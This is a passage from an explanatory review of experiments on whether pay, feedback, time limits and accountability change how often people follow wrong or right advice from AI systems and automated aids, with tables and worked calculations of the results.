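Feedback may be one reason pay drove people away from the honours formula. If people learn the result of each prediction, they see every failure of a rule that is right only 70% of the time, and those who badly want to be right may keep looking for something better. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1991 forecasting study in which harsh penalties for inaccuracy led people to experiment more and perform worse. In that study, pay improved performance only when the penalties were lenient.

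But higher pay does not always lead people to reject good advice when they get feedback. People betting on the lights saw the result of every bet, and higher pay still moved them towards the best strategy. Introzzi's participants also got feedback after every decision, and higher stakes did not make them follow the advice less.

The researchers told people in the honours experiment that the formula had a 70% success rate, so it is unlikely that they distrusted it because they did not know how good it was. The stated rate may have given paid participants a target to beat. The description of the Vienna algorithm covered the data and the property features it used, but gave no success rate.

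The most plausible explanation, in my reading of the designs, would be the type of answer.

The honours task had two possible answers, so using one's own judgment meant overriding the formula. A price estimate can combine a person's own guess with the algorithm's advice. If the true price is €100, someone who guessed €60 and saw advice of €110 ends up €15 too low if they give the advice a weight of 50%, and €10 too low if they give it 60%. Paid people could work harder on their own estimate and still give the algorithm more weight. Neither experiment varied the type of answer, so this explanation is a conjecture.

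Attitudes to algorithms may also have changed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, contrast people's widespread use of algorithmic advice with the distrust found in earlier research. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, found that participants would pay more for an algorithm's stock-price forecasts than for those of financial experts or peers, even though the algorithm did no better. They suggest that attitudes have shifted, particularly among students.

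A better opinion of algorithms would raise reliance among both paid and unpaid people, so it does not by itself explain why pay now increases reliance. It could explain this if pay makes people rely more on whichever source they think is more accurate, which may have been their own judgment in 1986 and the algorithm in Vienna.

The Vienna data only partly fit this account. Individual pay raised the weight of advice by 8 points among people the researchers classed as overconfident and by 15 points among the others. Even the overconfident people therefore followed the advice more under individual pay, rather than less. Their smaller increase is in the expected direction, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

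### Errors that a person could catch

In the Vienna experiment, relying more on the advice almost always helped, because people's own estimates added so little. Someone who moved 10 points closer to every piece of advice without thinking would look the same in the average as someone who worked out which advice to trust. The result therefore doesn't show whether pay would help people reject an AI system's mistakes.

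People had some chance to catch the algorithm's errors, because it used facts such as the district, the number of beds and the review score, but not the photos or the written description. A person might have noticed from a photo that an apartment was unusually luxurious and that the algorithm's price was too low. But pay did not significantly increase how much people's first estimates added to the algorithm's estimate in predicting the true price. Pay also increased people's reported use of the algorithm but left their reported use of such contextual information unchanged.

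Introzzi's experiment comes closer to testing whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the adviser stated how confident it was in each answer. Introzzi compared how participants used the advice with how a statistical model used it when making the best use of all the available information. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, participants scored 0.673 at low stakes and 0.689 at high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the adviser's confidence was only a general clue to its accuracy. Participants had no document to check or faulty step to find, though people overseeing an AI system often do.

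## Pay experiments in which the AI is often wrong

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes for an early, direct test of the effort model's prediction that people will follow wrong advice less often when a right answer pays more. Unlike the moving dots in Introzzi's experiment, a maze lets people check the AI's answer by tracing its route to see whether it runs through a wall. Holstein and colleagues note, however, that under the model the pull towards accepting advice disappears completely only if thinking takes no effort.

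### Fifty cents a maze

In this experiment, 114 people recruited online had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were hard, 50 squares by 50, and a simulated AI suggested an exit for each one. Half saw only the suggestion. The other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

Participants earned one cent for each right answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They did about eight mazes at each rate, so the larger bonus could roughly double the $4 they received for taking part. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes. Participants had seen it make a mistake during practice, but in the paid rounds nobody told them whether their answers were right.

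Participants followed wrong suggestions less often for 50 cents than for one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a difference of 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that reading, if people followed half of the wrong suggestions for one cent, they would follow about 28% for 50 cents, with an interval from 19% to 40%.

Drawing the route on the maze, which made the AI's errors easier to find, had a much larger effect than multiplying the pay by fifty. The effect was estimated at 2.47, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 8%.

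The effort model predicts the direction of this result, but money can't have been the only benefit people weighed. In pilot tests, people working alone solved 83.5% of mazes, averaged over easy and hard ones. If that figure held here, people working alone would be 8.5 percentage points more accurate than an AI that is right 75% of the time. The extra accuracy is worth about four cents when a maze pays 50 cents, but less than a tenth of a cent when it pays one cent. Hardly anyone would search a large maze for that little, so participants who did must have had another reason. A few told the researchers that they enjoyed the mazes.

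Everyone worked at both rates, which may have exaggerated the effect. One cent looks worse to someone who has just been earning 50, so part of the difference could come from people trying less hard at the low rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge sums of money against a reference point. They also analysed only the mazes on which the AI was wrong, so the larger bonus may also have led people to reject some correct suggestions without the analysis showing it.

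### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave studied how people respond to both right and wrong advice. All three of their main experiments used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

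The researchers secretly set the optional chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to be right or wrong at random on each puzzle. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were about 12 points more confident in their answers, on a 100-point scale, than people without it, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave looked for what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own without critically evaluating it. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. They count a case as surrender when someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and gave that answer. This count is probably too high, since many people reach the same wrong answer unaided.

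The third experiment tested whether pay and feedback reduce surrender. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone did one of the seven puzzles, at a random point, without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
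|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode wrong advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers, puzzles with a right chatbot | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, puzzles with a wrong chatbot | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers, puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical. If people ignored the quality of the advice, the rates of following right advice and overriding wrong advice would add up to 100%. They added up to 107.6% without pay and feedback and to 134.5% with them. In the group with pay and feedback, nearly nine in ten overrides of wrong advice led to the right answer.

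Even with pay and feedback, people got 18.7 percentage points fewer puzzles right with a wrong chatbot than with none. Without pay and feedback, the shortfall was 11.7 points. The difference between the two shortfalls could easily be due to chance, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong," and pay and feedback were not enough to meet that standard.

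Pay and feedback also reduced the benefit of having a chatbot. Without them, people got 49.6% of puzzles right with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, compared with 42.4% alone. In the group with both, people got 63.3% right with the chatbot and 64.2% alone, so it no longer helped on average. People who try harder on their own gain less from an adviser. To improve accuracy overall, the chatbot had to be right at least 31% of the time without pay and feedback, and about 53% of the time with them.

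Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Either could plausibly have worked alone. Enke and colleagues found that a large bonus significantly improved accuracy on this kind of puzzle, though not on their other tasks. Feedback could help because people who copy a wrong answer from the chatbot learn that it makes mistakes, and people who answer wrongly by instinct learn that the puzzles are trickier than they look. Adding two groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback, could separate the effects.

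Participants rated their confidence in each answer before any feedback, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right, but an employer could not have found the chatbot's errors by asking people which answers they were unsure of.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

Anyone with enough patience can solve a maze or a short puzzle, but sometimes people can't work out the answer to a question and it would be best to abstain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied how people choose between answering and abstaining, in five experiments with 3,132 people.

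Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad AI advice, but not how good AI advice usually is.

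Two experiments without money established that people abstain less often when they can ask the AI. In the first, people without AI abstained on 36% of questions, and people with it abstained on 6%. In the second, which used stored AI answers instead of live ones, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. Marcoccia and colleagues expected these stakes to make people abstain more often, but to have a smaller effect when AI was available.

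When the researchers explained the payment rule only once, at the start, it had no clear effect on abstention. When they repeated it with every question, abstention rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with AI. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, so the results don't support the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes. Even with the reminders, people with AI abstained only about a fifth as often as people without it.

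Stakes had a larger effect on how people used the advice. With stakes, the number of questions on which participants asked for advice, out of six, fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. Their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17% in the experiment that stated the rule once, and from 11% to 16% in the one with reminders.

In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer automatically, so they couldn't avoid it by not asking. Stakes still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have ignored some of the advice.

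The low scores of participants with AI and no stakes suggest that they copied almost all of the AI's answers. Of the 18 stored AI answers, one matches an accepted answer (a green turtle), and another partly matches (a white football kit with blue trim). Someone who always copied the AI would therefore have got between 6% and 11% right, about the same as these participants. People without AI got 27% or 28% right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the advice not only filled gaps in people's knowledge but also replaced answers they would have got right.

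### What an answer was worth

Each right answer adds ten cents and each wrong one subtracts ten, so we can calculate whether answering was a good bet. Marcoccia and colleagues report each participant's proportion of right answers, apparently out of all six questions, including any the person declined to answer. The proportion of wrong answers is then what remains after subtracting the right answers and the abstentions.

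| Participants with money at stake | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once, no AI | 33.4% | 45.5% | 21.1% | −1.2 cents |
| Rule stated once, AI on request | 17.3% | 80.9% | 1.8% | −6.4 cents |
| Reminders, no AI | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% | −0.6 cents |
| Reminders, AI on request | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% | −6.0 cents |
| Reminders, no AI (last experiment) | 27.1% | 33.6% | 39.3% | −0.7 cents |
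| Reminders, AI shown automatically | 14.3% | 78.6% | 7.1% | −6.4 cents |

Someone who abstained on every question would have finished with zero, ahead of the average participant in every group. Over six questions, people without AI lost between 3 and 7 cents on average, and people with AI lost between 36 and 39 cents. These figures assume that the proportions of right answers refer to all the questions. If they refer only to the questions people attempted, people lost about 7 cents per attempt with AI and 3 to 5 cents without it.

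Whether it is worth answering depends on the chance of being right and on the size of the loss relative to the gain:

> **Answer when the chance of being right is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss)**

A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People without AI were right on 42% to 45% of the questions they chose to answer, so they guessed slightly too often. People with AI were right on only 15% to 18% of the questions they answered.

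But people with AI did not expect to lose money. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, those with AI and money at stake gave an average rating of 73.5 out of 100. If that rating reflects their estimated chance of being right, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents per answer, but they actually lost about 6.5 cents.

Simply raising the stakes might therefore not bring abstention back. If a right answer earned $10 and a wrong one lost $10, the threshold for answering would still be 50%, and a person who felt 73.5% sure would still answer. That person would abstain only if the loss were at least about 2.8 times the gain, for example if a wrong answer lost 28 cents and a right one earned ten. Larger stakes could also work indirectly, by making people examine the advice more carefully and become less sure of it. There was little sign of this with ten-cent stakes, since average confidence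 with AI was 75.9% without stakes and 73.5% with them.

Some participants may also have doubted that anyone would collect the penalty. Their base payment was only £0.30, roughly what the average participant with AI stood to lose.

### Comparing the designs

| | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Shaw and Nave | Marcoccia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer | 1 cent or 50 cents | 20 cents and a lottery entry | 20 cents |
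| Share of the AI's answers that were wrong | About a quarter | About half | Nearly all |
| Feedback | Only in practice | After every answer, for the paid group | None described |
| How to find an error | Trace the route | Work through the puzzle | Remember the film |
| Could people avoid the advice? | No | Yes | Yes, except in the last experiment |

Pay seemed to help more with the puzzles than with the films. When the AI was wrong, the share of right answers rose by 15 percentage points on the puzzles and by 5 to 7 points on the film questions. The size of the stakes does not explain the difference, because a right answer was worth about 20 cents more than a wrong one in both. Each lottery entry added only about two cents if there was a single $20 prize.

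Much of the improvement on the puzzles may have had little to do with AI, because paid participants with feedback also did far better when they worked without a chatbot. Without pay or feedback, people with a wrong chatbot solved 72% as many puzzles as people working alone; with pay and feedback, they solved 71% as many. The paid participants were better at the puzzles and so caught more of the chatbot's errors, but a wrong answer still reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion.

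In the two film experiments with reminders, by contrast, stakes did not improve the accuracy of people without AI, who presumably either remembered a detail or did not. The gain among people with AI must therefore have come from relying on it less. Stakes raised their accuracy from 38% to 59% of the level of people without AI when they could ask for advice, and from 27% to 53% when the advice appeared automatically. These two experiments and the maze experiment gave people no feedback on the paid questions, so they are better evidence than the puzzle experiments that money by itself can reduce overreliance.

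How easily people can find an error probably matters more than the size of the bonus. In another of their experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the AI's route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, even though they received no bonus. At the other extreme, no bonus can help people recall a film they have never seen. Pay should matter most for errors that people can find only with effort. Even for these errors, pay can fail. A bonus did not reduce overreliance among fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

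Letting people choose whether to consult the AI made little difference in the film experiments. With stakes and reminders, people got 16% of answers right when they could choose and 14% when they could not, and they abstained about equally often. This is probably because people with a choice usually asked anyway, requesting advice on about three-quarters of the questions even with money at stake. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people an AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. That distinction still matters for research on when people turn to AI.

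Choosing whether to consult the chatbot may have mattered more with the puzzles, where people consulted it only about half the time. Among participants with pay and feedback, those who used it at most once got 60% right on puzzles where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 41% for those who used it more often. But people decided for themselves how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to adopt its wrong answers.

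Most workplace AI is right far more often than the systems in these experiments, so it matters whether pay also makes people reject good advice. The film experiments can't show this, because almost all of the advice was bad. Shaw and Nave's results are encouraging, because people with pay and feedback followed right advice slightly more often. If the rates in their experiment also held for an AI that is right in 95 of every 100 cases, pay and feedback would lead people to catch about one more error and wrongly override the AI about four fewer times per 100 cases. But the rates would probably change, because feedback on such an AI would mostly show people that it is right.

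## Experiments with time limits

Many researchers expect people to rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this expectation to test its proposed measure of how much programmers rely on AI tools. It gives 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 four hours, and treats a higher average score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure works. To support the expectation, it cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, including the hotel-review experiment by Haduong and Smith.

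Time limits usually made decisions faster and often made them worse. In some set-ups, but not all, they also led participants to follow wrong advice more often.

### Money and time on the same task

In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the same people worked under both kinds of pressure. Each participant judged 24 reviews: eight for the 50-cent bonus alone, eight with the added 80-cent penalty, and eight with the 30-second limit. The AI was right on four reviews in each set. Participants got feedback only on two practice reviews.

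| Condition | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per right answer | 52% | 55% |
| Added loss of 80 cents per error | 54% | 55% |
| 30-second limit | 51% | 52% |

These percentages are only a rough guide. Haduong and Smith report the same accuracies for all three groups of participants, who saw different explanations of the AI's predictions. But they also found, using statistical tests, that one group was more accurate than the others, so the figures cannot be right for every group.

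The threat of losing money made people work harder. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Their first answers were about two points more accurate than in the baseline condition, but their final answers were no better.

The time limit did the most harm. People took about 20 seconds per review, versus about 30 without a limit, and their final accuracy fell to 52%. Haduong and Smith blame rushing, which they liken to choking. Their claim that participants had plenty of time to spare is doubtful, because the reviews ran from 45 to 120 words, and at a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the longest would take the full 30 seconds just to read.

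RAIR and RSR show how people's use of the advice changed. The table compares each form of pressure with the baseline condition.

| Explanation | RAIR, loss-framed pay | RSR, loss-framed pay | RAIR, time limit | RSR, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | 6% lower | Little change | Lower |
| Highlighted words | Higher | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Written explanation | 5% lower | 8% lower | Lower | Lower |

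Only three of these changes were statistically significant in direct comparisons, all among people who read written explanations. Their RSR fell under loss-framed pay, and both their RAIR and RSR fell under the time limit. The AI was right on four of the eight reviews in each condition, and people's first answers were little better than guesses, so each ratio is noisy because it is based on about two reviews per person.

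Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI. Some clearly did, including the participant who "just went with it". But if people were simply following more advice, good and bad alike, their RAIR should have risen as their RSR fell. In both groups with explanations, both measures fell. People in these groups took less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

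### Why the penalty did not help

The loss-framed result reverses an earlier one. In the first version of their paper, released in October 2024 as *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith reported that people used AI advice better when the stakes were high. They collected new data for the later version and did not find the improvement again, so the first version is weak evidence that pressure improves the use of AI.

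In the effort model, raising the gap between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30 should reduce overreliance. It did not, most likely because people had so little skill at the task. They were right 52% of the time before seeing any advice, and the AI was right on 50% of these reviews. Thinking for themselves rather than following the AI therefore gained them two percentage points of accuracy, worth 1 cent per review at the lower stakes and 2.6 cents at the higher ones. The increase should change the behaviour of only those people who would make the effort for 2.6 cents but not for 1 cent.

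People also had no good way to tell how poor the advice was. If they believed the AI was right 70% of the time, it made sense to accept its predictions at either level of stakes. Ten participants said they began relying on the AI after its first few predictions matched their own judgment, but when both the person and the AI are close to guessing, their agreement is almost no evidence that either is right.

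The penalty may also have been weaker than it looked. Someone who was right 55% of the time would lose about 8.5 cents per review under loss-framed pay, or 68 cents over the eight reviews. But Haduong and Smith topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than $20 an hour. People who expected to finish below that rate had no money to lose from another mistake.

It is unclear whether the penalty affected cautious people more, because the experiment's two measures of caution contradict each other. A personality questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, while a series of choices between gambles classed 70% as risk-averse.

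### Explanations under pressure

Pressure affected the two kinds of explanation in the hotel-review experiment differently.

One group saw the words that had counted towards the AI's prediction highlighted in colour. Without added pressure, these people accepted correct advice less often (a lower RAIR) than people who saw no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar interface. Haduong and Smith suggest that people trusted the AI somewhat less because the highlights looked arbitrary. For instance, the system highlighted "is" as a sign that a review was genuine. Loss-framed pay brought RAIR back up, but no higher than for people who saw no explanation, so at best it offset the highlights' negative effect.

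Another group read a written explanation of up to 50 words. Haduong and Smith produced these by telling ChatGPT that a review was genuine, or that it was deceptive, and asking it to explain why. ChatGPT could therefore argue for a false label as well as a true one, but its explanations still improved both RAIR and RSR in the baseline condition. Perhaps the arguments for false labels were less convincing, and people with enough time noticed.

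Both kinds of pressure cancelled this benefit. The time limit may have done so because 50 words take about 12 seconds to read. The effect of loss-framed pay is harder to explain, because people had the time and used it. Haduong and Smith suspect that the penalty made them sceptical of generic explanations, such as one that a review "overly praises the hotel". Scepticism would explain the lower RAIR but not the lower RSR, because sceptical people should keep more of their own right answers when the AI disagrees.

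### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each reasoning puzzle and 257 others as long as they liked. Late answers counted as wrong. Using the chatbot was again optional, and its answers were right or wrong at random. Everyone did one puzzle without it.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
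| Followed right advice, when they consulted it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, when they consulted it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right answers with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Right answers on the puzzle without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

In the table, people under the time limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often than people with unlimited time, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about as often. A common retelling of this experiment wrongly says that time pressure made people defer to the chatbot more. PsyPost correctly reports that accuracy fell while reliance "remained strong".

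The mistaken version probably comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of their three experiments, in which time pressure roughly tripled the odds of cognitive surrender. Those odds compare following a wrong answer with overriding it and solving the puzzle correctly. Under time pressure, successful overrides fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong. Failed overrides, where the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one, rose by about 8 points to 13.8%.

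Under time pressure, the share of people who followed the AI's wrong answer rose by only about 4 points in the pooled analysis, to 80%. The figure for the second experiment alone is lower, at 72.3%, possibly because the two calculations treat late answers differently. Time pressure had a much larger effect on people who overrode the AI, raising the share of overrides that ended in another wrong answer from about a quarter to about seven in ten. An overseer under time pressure may well suspect that the AI is wrong but have no time to find the right answer.

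The fall in following right advice, from 80.3% to 67.4%, is harder to interpret because some people may have read the right answer and then failed to type it in time. If we take the rates at face value, people under the limit showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong, since they followed right advice slightly less often. But the change in how selectively people followed advice could be due to chance.

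The time limit made an unreliable chatbot more useful in one respect, because people did so much worse alone under the limit. Without a limit, those who consulted the chatbot on two or more puzzles got 80.0% right when it was set to be right and 20.4% when it was set to be wrong. With the limit, the figures were 71.3% and 12.1%. For these users to do better than people did on the puzzle without a chatbot, it had to be right about 44% of the time without a limit, but only about 35% of the time with one. The comparison is rough because these users chose to consult the chatbot, while the unaided figures cover everyone.

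People whose own accuracy fell did not consult the chatbot more often, although under the effort model they should have been more willing to take advice. This may be because typing a question and reading the reply uses up part of the 30 seconds, whereas advice already on the screen takes almost no time to accept.

### Advice that is already on the screen

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested advice of that kind. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, they saw its symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so they could always work out the best medicine or check the AI's suggestion. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a less effective one that earned half a point in about 20%, and a wrong one in the rest.

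In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's recommendation and a reason for it from the start, some had to answer before seeing these and could then revise, and some got a random mix of the three arrangements. Half of the conditions added two timers to the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but people could still continue. People without timers also had 20 minutes, so the timers added a sense of urgency without reducing the time available.

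| Arrangement | Seconds per alien, without → with timers | Average score, without → with timers | Overreliance, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people matched. When people saw the advice before answering, the timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that time pressure can make people follow more bad advice. Overreliance rose by less when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues call that increase marginal.

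When people saw the AI's advice first, time limits lowered their average score by only three points. Under the limits, they followed poor recommendations 18 percentage points more often. Because those recommendations made up 40% of the cases, the increase affected about 7 cases in 100, and half of those still earned half a point. People working without AI lost 15 points under the time limits.

Accuracy per case also doesn't measure how many cases people completed. Someone who got advice first could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, at 41 seconds each, and score about 22 points. Someone who had to answer first could treat about 22 and score about 17. Without timers, people who got advice first would score about 12. If the aim is to treat as many patients as possible and errors do little damage, the arrangement with the most overreliance is best. It could easily be the worst if a wrong medicine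 did serious harm, because more patients would get the wrong one.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. With the timers on, overreliance on advice that came first rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the small increase was that people kept working fast after the timers were switched off. The hotel-review experiment may have the same problem, because Haduong and Smith also put each person through every condition, in random order. If people who had done timed reviews also rushed the untimed ones, the comparison understates the effect of the time limit.

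### People who overrely

Some people consistently followed poor recommendations much more than others did. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into the half who overrelied more and the half who overrelied less. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires were poor predictors of which group a person would be in.

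People who overrelied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while those who overrelied more did not beat both. Under time limits, people who overrelied more averaged 70% on hard cases when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 55% when the advice came first. On easy cases, answering first slowed them down without noticeably improving their accuracy.

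This suggests slowing down only the people who overrely, and only on hard cases. But the researchers found the pattern while exploring data from the group that received a random mix of arrangements, so it is probably based on about two dozen people. In a later paper, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used a few questions with known answers to identify people who overrely and adapted the assistance to them, which improved the results of people and AI together. They also found signs that people's strategies depend on the kind of assistance they saw earlier, so a system that adapts its assistance to people's habits may also change those habits.

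### When in the decision time runs short

Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after answering for themselves may explain why time pressure raised overreliance more clearly in one arrangement than in others. Swaroop and colleagues appeal to anchoring, in which people begin from the first answer they have and adjust it with effort. Under time pressure, they stop adjusting sooner, so they stay near the AI's answer if it comes first but should stay near their own if they have already given one.

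In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used an answer-first set-up to test time limits on the first answer and the final decision separately. The effect of having less time to study the case before the first answer varied by task. Having less time for the final decision usually made people follow the AI less. This fits the anchoring account, because people tended to keep their first answers and needed time to be persuaded to change them.

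A deadline can also cause underreliance. Suppose a doctor has already reached a diagnosis when the AI gives a different one, and the doctor has ten seconds to respond. Rejecting the AI's answer is the quick option, so the doctor may do so even when the answer is correct.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with an AI system's estimate. They moved 49% of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 55% of the way under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) appears to analyse the same experiment, with some cases excluded, and reports a statistically significant increase from 48% to 54%. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence that hurried experts give more weight to AI.

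The experts had already given their own estimate of the percentage, but they may have anchored on the AI's figure because they had to estimate again with it in view. Their confidence was nearly the same without time pressure (3.65 out of 5) as with it (3.63). Whether the shift was a mistake depends on whether the experts' or the AI's estimates were better.

The effect of time pressure also depends on the quality and source of the advice. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice from either an AI or a human. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, people were biased against the AI advice that was 60% accurate. Time pressure reduced this bias but did not make people rely more on the AI advice that was 80% accurate. It made people agree with the human adviser more often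 only when the advice was 80% accurate.

Time pressure made people more discriminating about human advice and less discriminating about AI advice. This does not necessarily count against using AI in a hurry. If the patterns allowed only two answers, advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than guessing at random. In that case, people were wrong to lean against it, and the time limit partly corrected that mistake.

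### A trial of penalties under a time limit

Haduong and Smith varied money and time separately, so their experiment cannot show how a larger penalty affects people who are already hurried. In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky registered a trial that addresses this, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to have 400 people count objects in three rounds of 30 pictures, with a fixed time for each. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group.

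The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so copying it earns, on average, about 12.5 cents per picture at the lowest penalty, 8.3 cents at the middle one and 4.2 cents at the highest. If they have time, people can also count the objects themselves, which gives them a real chance of catching an error. That makes the task a better test of the effort model than judging hotel reviews, where people could barely do better than guessing.

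Participants click once to see the AI's answer and again to enter it as their own, so the researchers can separate asking for advice from following it, as in the film experiments. The researchers also ask people how accurate they think the AI is and let them bid for access to it in the last round. They expect people to attempt more pictures with AI, and to pay more for it when errors cost more.

Everyone in the trial has the same time limit, so it can test the effect of penalties under a deadline but not the effect of the deadline itself. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer also grows only from 37.5 to 62.5 cents, a smaller increase than in the hotel-review experiment. With 400 people, Chupak and colleagues calculate that they can detect an average change in accuracy of about 1.9 percentage points between working with and without AI. On the same assumptions, comparing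 two penalty groups of about 133 people each could reliably detect only a difference of about 4.7 points in how much the AI helps. The trial could therefore find no difference between the penalties even if they have a modest effect. The researchers scheduled the experiment to end in October 2026, and the registration, last updated that September, contains no results.

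## Responsibility and grave consequences: experiments and surveys

In the experiments on pay and time limits, nobody had to explain a mistake to a superior, and no third party suffered from one. Other researchers have studied these two pressures, mostly with simulated tasks and imagined scenarios.

### Answering for mistakes made with automation

Research on accountability and automated advice began in aviation, where computers warn pilots of problems and recommend actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simple version of the task. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and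 map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65%, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The aid still helped overall, as students with it handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

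In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a flight task of this kind to test whether accountability reduces such errors. They held different groups of students accountable for different parts of the job. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for response speed or target tracking did not have this benefit. An employer who holds reviewers accountable for how many cases they close should therefore not expect them to catch more of an AI system's errors.

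A smaller experiment also found that accountability helped. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

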